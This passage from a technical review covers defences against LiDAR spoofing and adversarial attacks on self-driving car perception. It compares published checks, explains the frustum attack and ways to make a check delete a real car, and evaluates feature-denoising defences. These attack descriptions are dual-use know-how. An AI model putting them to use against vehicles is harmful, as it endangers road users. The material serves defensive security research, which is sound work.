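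An injected point also leaves a small gap, because the LiDAR keeps only the strongest echo in each direction and loses the real point behind it. An attacker needs fewer of these gaps to create a convincing shadow at greater distances. In KITTI, a patch of road 2 metres square holds about 860 points at 5 to 10 metres, so an attacker with 200 points can clear less than a quarter of it. At 15 to 20 metres the patch holds about 200 points, so the same attacker can clear all of it. Hau and colleagues therefore put the method's effective range at 10 metres.

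Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the LiDAR past the corners of each box to find where the shadow should fall. For an object of height $h$ at distance $d$, and a LiDAR mounted at height $H$, the shadow has length

$$l = d \, \frac{h}{H-h} .$$

With the LiDAR 2 metres up, a child 1.2 metres tall standing 8 metres away casts a shadow 12 metres long. The method examines only the lowest 20 cm of the shadow, because branches and signs would otherwise add stray points.

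Real shadows still contain a few points, so each point gets a weight

$$w = 0.5^{\,u/\alpha} \times 0.5^{\,v/\alpha},$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and $v$ runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge. Points at the far end or the edge count least, since a slightly misplaced shadow would pick them up anyway. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 marks the shadow as abnormal.

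This rule gives an attacker a new way to hide a real pedestrian. A single point injected just behind the pedestrian can push the score over the limit, so the defence itself could make the car dismiss them. Hau and colleagues add a second step for this case. Ordinary points from the road form many clusters behind a false object, while a real shadow with a few injected points has almost none. A small classifier told the two apart with about 96% accuracy, and an attacker starting from an empty shadow would need at least 200 points to fool it.

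Those tests used the dataset's labelled boxes. A detector's boxes are less exact, and a misplaced box puts the expected shadow over road that the beams did reach. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) ran Shadow-Catcher on boxes from PointPillars with the recommended limit of 0.2. This cut average precision for cars on clean data from 72.3 to 50.6. A looser limit avoids most of that loss but lets more false cars through.

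### Parts that do not look like a car

Xiao and colleagues base their defence on the relation between an object's distance and its point density. A nearby car returns many more points per cubic metre than a distant one, so a few dozen points spread over a car-sized box 6 metres away are suspicious. A fixed density limit would also reject real cars partly hidden behind others, so the researchers trained a small network, the local objectness predictor (LOP), to learn the relation from examples.

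LOP divides the scene into columns 1 metre square. For each column it takes the points inside, together with their distance from the LiDAR, and predicts whether they belong to a real object. The training labels come from KITTI's ordinary boxes, so the developer needs no examples of attacks. To check a detected car, LOP looks at the columns that its box covers and deletes the car if no more than half of them look real. (A stricter setting uses 60%.)

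The tests covered three attacks and three detectors. In most cases LOP removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier check removed less than 30% at a similar loss of accuracy. On clean data, average precision for cars rose by 0.3 to 1.7 points, presumably because LOP also removes some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to LOP and used PGD to raise the detector's confidence and LOP's score together. LOP reduced the attack's success rate against PointPillars from 45% to 13%. Without LOP, the same attack succeeded less than 13% of the time against the other two detectors, so the results for those detectors show little about the defence.

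### Objects without a past

A real car does not suddenly appear 6 metres ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this fact in a method called 3D-TC2. A motion-prediction network uses the previous 20 scans to predict what should occupy each cell of a top-down grid in the current scan. The method then lays the detector's boxes over this grid and raises an alarm if most cells in a "car" box have another label, usually "background".

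The majority vote rejected 98% of false cars but only about half of false pedestrians. It also rejected 95% of the false cyclists reported by PointPillars, but it would reject most real cyclists too, because only about 1% of cells in the boxes of real cyclists close ahead carried the label "cyclist".

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid boxes and labels altogether and compare the points themselves. Their method estimates how every point moved between scans, using a small network that it optimises afresh for each pair of scans. The loss has two parts,

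$$L = \alpha L_{\text{chamfer}} + \beta L_{\text{coherence}} .$$

The first loss term is small when each moved point lies close to a point in the next scan. The second penalises neighbouring points in the same cluster for moving differently, which stops real points from drifting towards injected ones. ADoPT then moves the points from past scans to their estimated current positions, merges them with the new scan and clusters the combined points. It raises an alarm when a cluster contains only points from the new scan.

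Cho and colleagues tested other checks on the same nuScenes data, and CARLO did very badly. It raised an alarm in about 48% of frames with a false object and 47% of frames without one, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. Cho and colleagues attribute this to bounding boxes that fit their objects loosely. The nuScenes LiDAR also has half as many beams as KITTI's. In addition, the researchers counted false alarms per frame, however many objects the frame contained, which is a harder test than counting them per object.

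Both time-based methods depend on the false object having no history in earlier scans. You et al. tested only objects that lasted a single frame. An attacker who keeps spoofing gives the object a history, because the false points enter the past scans too. A real object can also lack a history, such as a child who steps out from behind a van, and wrongly dismissing that child would be the worst error a check could produce.

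The table gives the published figures for all five checks. Except where it says otherwise, each comes from the researchers who proposed the method.

| Check | Input | False objects caught | False alarms | Time | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | One scan and its boxes | About 95% | At most 0.5% of its alarms; 47% of clean frames in Cho and colleagues' test | 8.5 ms per vehicle | False cars close ahead, KITTI |
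| Shadow-Catcher | One scan and its boxes | 94% | 6.9% of real objects | 3 to 21 ms per object | False cars, pedestrians and cyclists close ahead, KITTI |
| LOP | One scan and its boxes | At least 70% in most cases | No separate rate; clean precision for cars rose | 9 ms per scan when optimised | Three attacks that create false cars, KITTI |
| 3D-TC2 | 21 scans and the latest boxes | Cars 98%, pedestrians 47% to 57%, cyclists 46% to 95% | 16% to 21% of clean frames in Cho and colleagues' test | 24 ms per scan | Single-frame false objects, nuScenes |
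| ADoPT | Several scans, no boxes | Over 85% | Under 10% of clean frames | A fresh optimisation for every scan | Dense and sparse false objects, nuScenes |

The reported running times are hard to compare. CARLO takes 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, so a street with ten cars would take 85 milliseconds, most of the 100 milliseconds between scans at 10 scans a second. Xiao and colleagues measured about half a second per scan for their own version of CARLO's faster ratio. Their first version of LOP took 1.3 seconds per scan because it processed every column in the scene. The 9-millisecond figure is for a version written for the driving system Apollo that skips empty columns and columns outside the boxes.

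### Agreement between camera and LiDAR

The camera provides another test, because a laser aimed at the LiDAR does not put a car in the camera image. Detectors that fuse data from both sensors apply this test without an added module. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) injected false cars a short distance ahead of the vehicle, without regard to the camera image. The attack's success rate was generally below 5% against three of the four fusion detectors. The fourth, EPNet, was still vulnerable, probably because it reports objects on weak evidence. Nearly 40% of its detections on unattacked data were false.

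LIFE (Liu and Park, 2021) checks stereo camera and LiDAR data for signs of an attack. It projects the objects detected by the LiDAR into the image and checks whether they match those the cameras detect. It also compares the distances of selected image features with the LiDAR's measurements, and uses learned predictions to check whether each sensor's data are plausible.

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that passes such comparisons. A single image shows the direction of a car but not its distance. The edges of the car in the image bound a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. If the attacker injects LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum of a real car, the image shows a car in that direction, and the fusion model may place it at the false distance. This frustum attack requires no access to the camera, no knowledge of the model and little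 precision, since randomly scattered points worked about as well as points in the shape of a car. In one example, 20 points placed 7 metres behind a real car made the detector report the car farther back than it was, even though the car itself had 238 points.

In simulations on KITTI, the researchers tried many combinations of distance and number of points for each real car. For almost all the detectors, nearly every car had at least one combination that produced a false object between 15 and 60 metres. These figures are for an attacker who always finds the best combination, so a real attacker would succeed less often.

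They also rebuilt CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher. CARLO and SVF greatly reduced simple spoofing close in front of the vehicle, as Sun and colleagues had reported. But at 30 metres, CARLO made almost no difference even to simple spoofing, because a car-sized box covers a much smaller angle at that distance. Few beams cross it, so the ratio of points behind it is not very informative.

The frustum attack was even harder to detect. In these tests, the false car lay 5 to 16 metres behind a real one, in its shadow. Hardly any beams reach that space, so CARLO detects none passing through the false car. The ground behind the false car is also already as empty as it would be behind a real one, so the attack passes Shadow-Catcher's check.

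| Detector | Attacks that still worked with CARLO | Attacks that still worked with Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |
| Frustum PointNet (fusion) | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD (fusion) | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet (fusion) | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

Hallyburton and colleagues tested SVF only on PointPillars, where 90.3% of the attacks still worked. The most damaging result, in the last column, is that Shadow-Catcher rejects two thirds of real objects, which makes it unusable whatever else it catches. They attribute this to noise in the estimated shadows and note that the original Shadow-Catcher study tuned its settings on the test data. They did not run LIFE, but argued from its design that it would fail. Its developers had already reported trouble with false points behind or very near real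 objects.

An attacker can use CARLO to hide a real car. Random points injected behind the car look like beams that went through it, so CARLO removes the car from the detections. With 200 points, this worked more than 40% of the time at 50 metres.

Checking detections over time might not stop the frustum attack, because the attacker can move the false object smoothly. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated ten injections over two seconds that made a car at a junction appear to accelerate towards the victim. Their tracker, which discarded implausible jumps, accepted eight of the ten detections and predicted a collision in about a second. Using a real LiDAR, they also slid injected points along the frustum, though both the LiDAR and the laser were stationary.

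### Later work on distant and moving fakes

LOP and ADoPT both appeared after the frustum attack, but neither method's published tests include it. Xiao and colleagues restrict their attacker to false cars 5 to 10 metres away, arguing that a car will steer around anything farther off. LOP's density test is strong at that range. In KITTI, however, a real car 35 to 40 metres away returns only about 73 points on average, so a fake made of 65 injected points would have a normal density at that distance, and LOP would probably miss it.

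In their 2025 survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that false objects within 5 metres are difficult to produce against modern LiDARs and robust detectors. They consider a moving false object at medium range more feasible, because the car's prediction software can extend its path into a collision and trigger hard braking. If they are right, most of these checks work best at close range, where attacks are becoming least practical.

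More recent defences mostly use other methods. The 2026 fingerprinting chip described earlier examines the returning pulse before it is converted into a point, so placing a false point plausibly within a frustum would not help the attacker. The 2025 and 2026 methods for uncovering hidden vehicles do not address false ones. Agreement between sensors remains a weak point, and *Safety in Embodied AI* lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

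### Why real surfaces pass

Cardboard beside a car or a shaped object on its roof passes nearly all these tests because it is physically there. It stops laser beams, so there is no free space where there should be a surface, and it casts a real shadow and has the right point density for its distance. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to fail against an adversarial object that stands on the road as the car approaches, because the object is present in every scan. MSF-ADV, which uses a specially shaped traffic cone, also keeps the camera and the LiDAR in agreement.

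CARLO, Shadow-Catcher, LOP and 3D-TC2 are also poorly suited to such attacks, because they examine boxes that the detector has produced, and an object that hides a car from the detector leaves no box.

The one exception is physical objects that make a detector report something much larger than themselves, so that most of the detector's bounding box contains no surface. Xiao and colleagues tested LOP on simulated points from a small roadside object designed to look like a car. Under this attack, PointRCNN's average precision for cars was 61.6 without a defence and 70.8 to 72.8 with LOP.

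Xiao and colleagues argue that hiding attacks matter less because the attacker cannot choose the victim and a printed object would be found after the first accident. This is a fair point about printed objects, but it does not apply to lasers, which Sato and colleagues have since used to hide a pedestrian from a moving car.

### Counting false alarms

A false alarm rate that seems low in a paper can be too high for driving. A LiDAR that scans 10 times a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A check that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them would raise 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

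None of the measured rates is that low. Cho and colleagues' comparison implies that ADoPT gave false alarms in about 4.5% of clean frames in their test with dense false objects, which would mean about 1,600 an hour. Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% false-alarm rate is per object, so if a scene has ten real objects and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.931^{10}$, or 51% per frame.

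CARLO's figure of 0.5% needs care for a different reason. It is the share of alarms that were wrong in a test where every scan contained a false car. That works out at roughly one false alarm per 200 scans, about 170 an hour. On an ordinary drive with no attacker, every one of CARLO's alarms would be wrong. (The real cars it flagged in that test were all at least 40 metres away, so most would not have changed how the vehicle drove.)

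Because attacks are rare, alarms from even a very good attack detector are hard to trust. Suppose a car faces one 10-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector checks 10 frames per second, catches 90% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then raises 90 correct alarms and about 36,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 400 is real.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the 36 false alarms an hour to about one in 28,000 hours. But Hau and colleagues traced Shadow-Catcher's false alarms to larger objects standing behind real ones, and a pedestrian in front of a van may stay there for many frames. Waiting for three frames also takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 5 metres.

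### What the car should do after an alarm

If the alarm concerns a false object, deleting its box is enough to correct the scene, and CARLO and LOP do this automatically. The risk is that they delete a real object. Xiao and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in a typical system running at 30 frames a second, the tracker accepts a new object after 6 frames but drops a known one only after 60, so an occasional wrong deletion has no effect. This argument holds for random errors, but not for an attacker who makes CARLO delete the same car in every frame, or for a pedestrian who has just appeared and has no track yet.

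Braking is the other obvious response. Sun and colleagues recommend emergency braking when an attacker can inject so many points, around 1,500, that no check can distinguish the false car from a real one. You and colleagues likewise say that a car should prioritise preventing a collision when detection fails. But sudden braking is often what the attacker wants, since the car behind may not stop in time. If the object is still some distance away, the car could keep planning around it as a possible obstacle, slow down gradually and wait for more scans or another sensor to show whether it is real.

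Hau and colleagues also suggest using alarms as hints for passengers or operators, or to help analyse recordings after an incident. False alarms do much less harm in these uses because nobody has to act on them within a second.

A hidden object is a harder problem because deleting boxes cannot restore it and an alarm alone does not locate it. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reverse the shadow test by searching the point cloud for empty regions and then locating whatever is causing them, without relying on the detector's boxes. They report high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and precise distance estimates. A planner can brake for an obstacle at a known distance without knowing whether it is a car or a cyclist. The methods described earlier that clean a suspicious cluster and rerun the detector go further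 and recover a labelled box.

All of these methods work only if the hidden object's points or its shadow remain in the LiDAR data. Laser flooding destroys the points and probably fills the shadow too. The car may detect the attack, but it then has to rely on its cameras or slow down until the LiDAR works again.

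## Denoising the feature map

The simplest feature-level defence, feature denoising, filters the feature maps inside the backbone or just after it. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which found that changes to an image too small to see grew into large, visible noise in the network's feature maps.

### How a small change grows

Each number in a feature map is roughly a weighted sum of pixel values. If the sum covers $n$ pixels with weights of typical size $w$, and random noise changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, most of the changes cancel out and the sum shifts by about $\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon$. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they all push the sum the same way, which shifts it by $n w \epsilon$. With 10,000 pixels, that is 100 times the shift from random noise of the same strength. This is only a rough guide, because a real network has many layers with nonlinear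 steps between them.

Zhu and colleagues measured this growth in the comparison of BEVFormer and DETR3D described earlier. PGD changed each pixel by at most one brightness level, yet the normalised squared error of the image features was about 4.8 for both models. If this error is defined in the usual way, as the squared change divided by the squared size of the original features, the change was about twice as large as the original features.

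This growth is a problem for defences that clean the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained two networks to remove adversarial noise from pictures before they reached a classifier. Against changes of up to 16 brightness levels, one network removed about 60% of the difference from the clean picture but left the classifier's accuracy at 14%. The other removed less than a fifth of the difference but raised accuracy to 37%. Small remnants of the noise grew again as they passed through the classifier, so making a picture closer to the original didn't necessarily make its classification more accurate.

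Liao and colleagues responded by training the image filter to restore the classifier's features instead of the pixels. APC, the point-cloud purifier described earlier, does something similar. Xie, Wu and colleagues filtered the features directly in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They had noticed that a clean image activates the feature map mostly where there is meaningful content, while an attacked image also activates it over irrelevant background. This noise is large and in the wrong place, so it should be easier to filter out than a faint change to every pixel.

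That argument has a weak point. Xie and colleagues could see the noise easily but found it hard to measure, because adding a filter and retraining changes the scale of all the features. The noise may also have overwhelmed the real signal by the time the filter acts, leaving little to recover.

### Non-local means

The filter that worked best for Xie and colleagues was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces each cell of the feature map with a weighted average of cells from the whole map, and similar cells get more weight:

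$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers in cell $i$, $f$ measures how similar two cells are, and dividing by $C(x)$, the sum of the weights, makes the weights add up to 1. An ordinary blur averages a cell with its neighbours, whereas non-local means can average a patch of road with other patches of road on the far side of the map, which smooths the road without mixing a car into it.

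A small example shows what the filter removes. Each of six cells holds a single number $x_i$, the similarity between two cells is $f = e^{-(x_i - x_j)^2}$, and a cell's average excludes its own value. The weight between two cells is 1 if their values are equal and $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, if their values are 1 and 3.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated spike, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
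| Isolated spike, after | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| False object, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False object, after | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The spike in cell 4 resembles none of the other cells. All five have the same small weight, so their average is 1 and the spike disappears. In the false object, cell 4 has two cells just like it, each with a weight of 1, and three background cells with a weight of 0.018. Its new value is

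$$\frac{2 \times 3 + 3 \times 0.018 \times 1}{2 + 3 \times 0.018} = 2.95 .$$

The false object survives the filter because its cells support one another, as a real car's cells would, and the filter cannot distinguish the two.

The formula that Xie and colleagues used includes the cell itself. In the example this would protect the spike, which is perfectly similar to itself and would only fall to 2.83. Real cells contain hundreds of numbers, though, and a spike in one of them leaves the cell looking much like its neighbours. For the version of the filter that did best, the similarity is

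$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j) / \sqrt{d}},$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned transformations and $d$ is the number of values in a cell. Ignoring the transformations, take a cell with 256 values and a spike of 4 in one that is normally 0. The spike raises the cell's similarity to itself by a factor of $e^{16/16}$, or 2.7. In an average over hundreds of similar road cells, a weight of 2.7 hardly counts.

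A small real object can look like a spike. *SimpleBEV* (2024), which describes a fusion detector similar to BEVFusion, uses ground cells 0.6 metres wide, so a pedestrian fills only one or two. Convolutions spread the pedestrian's features over neighbouring cells, which gives some protection, but a strong filter would still be more likely to remove pedestrians than cars.

### Denoising blocks in image classifiers

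Xie and colleagues did not simply replace the feature map with its filtered version. Their denoising block passes the filtered map through a learned layer $W$, which mixes the values within each cell, and adds the result to the original:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i .$$

In the six-cell example with $W = 1$, background cells come out at about 2 and the spike at 4, so the spike falls from three times the background to twice. The false object stays at 2.9 times the background. Later layers have to deal with what remains of the spike and the false object. Removing $W$, one of the two additions to the filter, reduced accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the other addition, the original map, the network failed to train.

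"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152, a large image classifier, and trained the whole network adversarially with 30-step PGD. Even without the blocks, training took 52 hours on 128 graphics cards. In the white-box tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the blocks, which makes the results more trustworthy than most in this field.

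| Attack on ResNet-152, up to 16 brightness levels | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added a little over 3 points in each case. The best earlier method scored 27.9% against the 10-step attack, so most of the improvement over it came from better adversarial training, although that method protected a different network. Xie and colleagues adversarially trained all the networks in these attack tests, so the results do not show what denoising could do alone.

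To check whether the gain came merely from making the network larger, they built "null" blocks that kept the learned layer $W$ but left out the filter. These had the same number of parameters as several of the denoising blocks, and every kind of denoising block beat them under white-box attack. The result was less clear for black-box attacks. Accuracy was 43.1% without blocks, 44.1% with null blocks and 46.4% with non-local means, while filters that averaged only nearby cells reached between 43.6% and 44.4%. Averaging over the whole map therefore seems to matter.

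In ResNet-152 networks trained without attacks, the denoising blocks changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.2 points, about as much as accuracy varies between two runs of the same network. The smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.7 points.

### An adversarial object on the roof

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, applied feature denoising to a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR. In an earlier paper, Tu's group had hidden cars from LiDAR detectors with a specially shaped object on the roof. Here they optimised the object's colours as well as its shape, and simulated how it would look to both sensors. A single object had to work on every vehicle in the dataset.

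On XENITH, a private dataset with 77,818 labelled vehicles, the attack made the detector miss the vehicle or report a false one in 49.8% of cases. The success rate was 49.6% for an object optimised only against the camera, 15.3% for one optimised only against the LiDAR, and 9.2% for one with a random shape and colours. The image features were the weak point, so Tu and colleagues put non-local means blocks after every residual block of the image backbone, where the feature maps have not yet been projected into 3D.

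They combined the blocks with adversarial training. Generating a new object for each training step would have taken far too much computation, so they kept one object throughout and updated it five times for every update of the detector.

| Defence | Vehicles hidden | Attacks causing either error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| JPEG compression of the image | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | 15.0% |
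| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.6% | 10.8% |

Most of the protection again came from adversarial training, but denoising more than halved the number of vehicles still missed. The full defence lowered average precision on clean data only from 84.6 to 84.0. That is a good result against a printable object that looks consistent to both sensors, although Tu and colleagues warn that training against one kind of attack may not protect against others.

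False positives were much harder to prevent. Even with both defences, the share of attacks that produced one fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. The figures in the table suggest that the denoising blocks contributed almost nothing to this drop. Adding them reduced the rate of hidden vehicles by 4.3 points and the overall success rate by 4.2, so the false positive rate can hardly have fallen. Some false positives have little to do with the attack, since a random object produced a false positive in 4.2% of cases on the undefended detector.

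Many of the false objects appeared far from the real one. Tu and colleagues trace them to the way the detector matches pixels to LiDAR points. Two things that are 50 metres apart on the road can be a few pixels apart in the image, so a small matching error assigns features from the adversarial object to a LiDAR point far behind it. Such errors are common because a cell in an image feature map draws on pixels beyond the object's edge, and because the LiDAR scans continuously while the camera captures a single moment, so the two are never perfectly aligned. A filter in the image backbone acts before this matching, so it cannot correct the errors.

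The six-cell example suggests another reason for the same pattern. To produce a box on empty road, an attack has to give the detection head features that resemble an object's, and non-local means preserves groups of similar cells. To hide a vehicle, an attack only has to disrupt the vehicle's features, and scattered noise may be enough.

### BFDM: denoising after fusion

*BFDM* (Wu, 2025), a master's thesis at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, applies the filter after fusion instead of before it, on the top-down grid in which BEVFusion has combined camera and LiDAR features. In the noise test by Zhuo and colleagues described earlier, repairing this kind of map also worked better than repairing the image features. Wu leaves the backbone unchanged and inserts two modules.

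Patch-wise non-local means (PNLM) divides the grid into non-overlapping windows and averages similar cells within each window. Comparing every pair of cells in a 180 × 180 grid would take more than a billion comparisons, but using windows of 6 × 6 cells, for example, reduces this to about 1.2 million. Wu uses PNLM to suppress sharp spikes. However, a false object that fills a whole window passes through unchanged because there are no background cells to average it with.

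Augmented multi-head self-attention (AMHSA) then processes the whole map to restore consistency between distant parts and remove noise that PNLM missed. Self-attention is essentially a learned version of the non-local means described above, and "multi-head" means that several such averages run in parallel, each with its own measure of similarity. Wu adds convolutions of several sizes, which capture local shapes, and processes rotated and mirrored versions of the features. A learned filter seems worth the added complexity, since simple Gaussian smoothing of BEV features did not help against camouflage in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026).

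Wu tested BFDM on nuScenes with FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the results on clean data and under the strongest attack, white-box AutoPGD with 20 steps. The last column, $2 \times \text{NDS} - \text{mAP}$, isolates the half of the NDS that measures box quality.

| | NDS | mAP | Box quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, BEVFusion | 0.5280 | 0.4867 | 0.569 |
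| Clean, with BFDM | 0.5701 | 0.5620 | 0.578 |
| AutoPGD-20, BEVFusion | 0.3217 | 0.1899 | 0.454 |
| AutoPGD-20, with BFDM | 0.5116 | 0.4493 | 0.574 |

Under attack, the ordinary model lost 61% of its clean mAP and the defended model lost 20%. If these figures are correct, BFDM is far more effective than the denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues, and it improves clean accuracy, which most defences reduce. Both results are surprising enough to need further checking.

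### Where the clean gain may come from

BFDM raised clean mAP by 7.5 points. The clean data contain no adversarial noise, so removing it cannot explain the gain. The new modules add trained parameters, and self-attention lets distant parts of the map influence each other, which could help any detector. The modules may also have had training that the ordinary model did not. Wu attributes the gain to regularisation, meaning that the modules stop the model from relying on accidental details.

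Denoising might still contribute. Feature maps contain errors even without an attack, and *BEVDiffuser* (2025) improved detection on unattacked inputs by using denoised BEV maps as additional training targets. But Xie and colleagues gained at most 0.7 points on clean images from a similar filter.

Wu could test whether the gain on clean data comes from denoising or from the added parameters and training by using a control like the null blocks of Xie and colleagues. This would mean replacing PNLM and AMHSA with plain convolutions of the same size, training them for just as long, and measuring how much of the gain remained. Wu's ablation study found that each added component of AMHSA improves robustness, but removing a component usually removes parameters too, so the extra parameters may explain some of the improvement.

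Under attack, mAP rose by 25.9 points. If the modules simply make BEVFusion a better detector, up to 7.5 of those points may reflect the clean gain rather than resistance to attacks. The other 18.4 points would still be a large improvement.

### A low starting point

Wu's ordinary BEVFusion is much weaker than the published model. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), who developed the version Wu cites, report an NDS of 0.714 and an mAP of 0.685 on the nuScenes validation data. The BEVFusion of Liang and colleagues scores almost the same (0.710 and 0.679, as reported in *SimpleBEV*), so confusing the two models would not explain the gap.

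One likely explanation is that Wu used nuScenes-mini, a sample of ten scenes that developers use to try out their code. Only two scenes are for validation, with about 80 labelled moments instead of the 6,019 in the full validation set. In *多模態感測融合之 3D 邊框回歸精度及其環境強健性敏感度分析*, a student project on how poor images affect BEVFusion, 王, 曾 and colleagues ran the official model on this sample and got scores close to Wu's.

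| Model | Data | NDS | mAP | Box quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | Full validation | 0.714 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| PointPillars, LiDAR only (Liu and colleagues) | Full validation | 0.613 | 0.523 | 0.703 |
| BEVFusion (王 and colleagues) | nuScenes-mini | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.586 |
| BEVFusion (Wu) | nuScenes | 0.528 | 0.487 | 0.569 |

Box quality is the most informative column. It is just below 0.6 in both the student project and Wu's clean results. A poorly trained model or a weaker LiDAR backbone could explain Wu's low mAP, but probably not the low box quality, since even the much older PointPillars reaches 0.703 on the full data. A small sample can produce such values however good the detector is, because the scoring code gives any class missing from the sample an average precision of zero and the largest possible errors. A user of the official BEVFusion code raised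 the same issue in MIT HAN Lab's *Issues* in 2023, in an entry about lower scores on nuScenes-mini.

This evidence is circumstantial, since Wu's abstract names only nuScenes. If Wu did use the small sample, two scenes are too few to show how well the defence works in general, and a few vehicles that stay in view for many frames could account for much of the difference. The clean gain would also be less impressive, because Wu's model with BFDM reached an mAP of 0.562, slightly below the 0.575 that 王 and colleagues got from the official model without added modules. In that case, the modules may have done little more than compensate for a weak starting model.

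### Whether the attack passed through the filter

Wu distinguishes white-box from grey-box attacks but does not explain in the abstract which parts of the system each attacker knew. The white-box attack may have used the gradients of the ordinary BEVFusion but not those of PNLM and AMHSA, which would have made the attack much easier to defend against.

This kind of ambiguity has misled readers before. Liao and colleagues called some of their attacks white-box because the attacks were generated with full access to the classifier. They acknowledge in a footnote that the proper term is "oblivious", since the attacks ignored the denoiser in front of the classifier.

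Wu's improvement is large enough to call for caution. Wu gained 26 points of mAP without retraining the backbone, while Xie and colleagues gained about 3 points from denoising, on top of very thorough adversarial training, when the attacker could compute gradients through the filter. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Wu may have trained the new modules on attacked data, which would amount to adversarial training of a small part of the network. An attack that ignored the modules would also explain the gain.

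Even if the attack did pass through the modules, 20 steps may not have been enough. The accuracy of Xie and colleagues' best network fell from 55.7% after 10 steps of PGD to 45.5% after 100, then only to 42.6% after 2,000. AutoPGD makes better use of each step than PGD, but a longer run would show whether BFDM's score had stopped falling.

All three of Wu's attacks make small digital changes, which feature denoising seems best suited to counter. Wu leaves other kinds of attack and tests on other datasets to future work. A poster that looks like a vehicle in the camera image, or a false car injected by a laser, would probably produce a compact group of similar cells in the BEV map, like the false object that survived in the six-cell example.

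## Rebuilding the feature map from a prediction

The filters in the previous section use only the current frame, so they cannot distinguish a compact group of false cells from a real object. A car also has the feature map from a moment earlier and a record of its movement since then. A network can use these to predict what the current map should contain, then take from the current frame only what fits the prediction. Zhuo and colleagues' RESBev module does this with BEV features.

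### One frame through RESBev

RESBev sits between the backbone and the detection head and processes each frame in five steps.

1. A small convolutional network compresses the previous BEV map from 200 × 200 cells to 25 × 25 tokens. Each token is a list of 256 numbers that summarises a block of 8 × 8 cells.
2. A second small network turns the car's own motion since that frame (15 numbers for its movement and rotation) into one more token.
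3. A transformer with four layers processes all 626 tokens together and predicts the tokens for the current moment. A decoder expands them into a full map, $f^{\text{pred}}$.
4. The current camera images pass through the ordinary backbone and give the current map, $f^{\text{cur}}$, which an attack may have corrupted. Cross-attention compares each cell of the predicted map with the cells of the current map and returns a weighted average of the current cells, in which the best matches count most.
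5. A learned gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this average to add to the prediction:

$$f^{\text{rec}} = f^{\text{pred}} + \alpha \cdot \text{CrossAttn}(f^{\text{pred}}, f^{\text{cur}}).$$

The detection head receives the rebuilt map $f^{\text{rec}}$, which also becomes the "previous map" for the next frame. With $\alpha = 0$, the module does not use the current images. It never scales down the prediction, so if the prediction contains a car that has since driven away, the second term has to cancel that car.

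Zhuo and colleagues train the module on pairs of frames. They always corrupt the current images, using FGSM, PGD, fog, excess brightness or missing frames, and they corrupt the previous images only some of the time. The target is $f^{\text{clean}}$, the map that the same backbone produces from the undamaged current images:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_p \|f^{\text{pred}} - f^{\text{clean}}\|^2 + \lambda_r \|f^{\text{rec}} - f^{\text{clean}}\|^2 .$$

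The first term is the ordinary loss for detection or segmentation. The other two push the prediction and the rebuilt map towards the clean map.

### Why predict, and why in BEV features

Two preliminary tests led to this design. They showed that repair works best on the BEV features, as described earlier, and that these features change less from frame to frame under noise than image features do, which makes them easier to predict.

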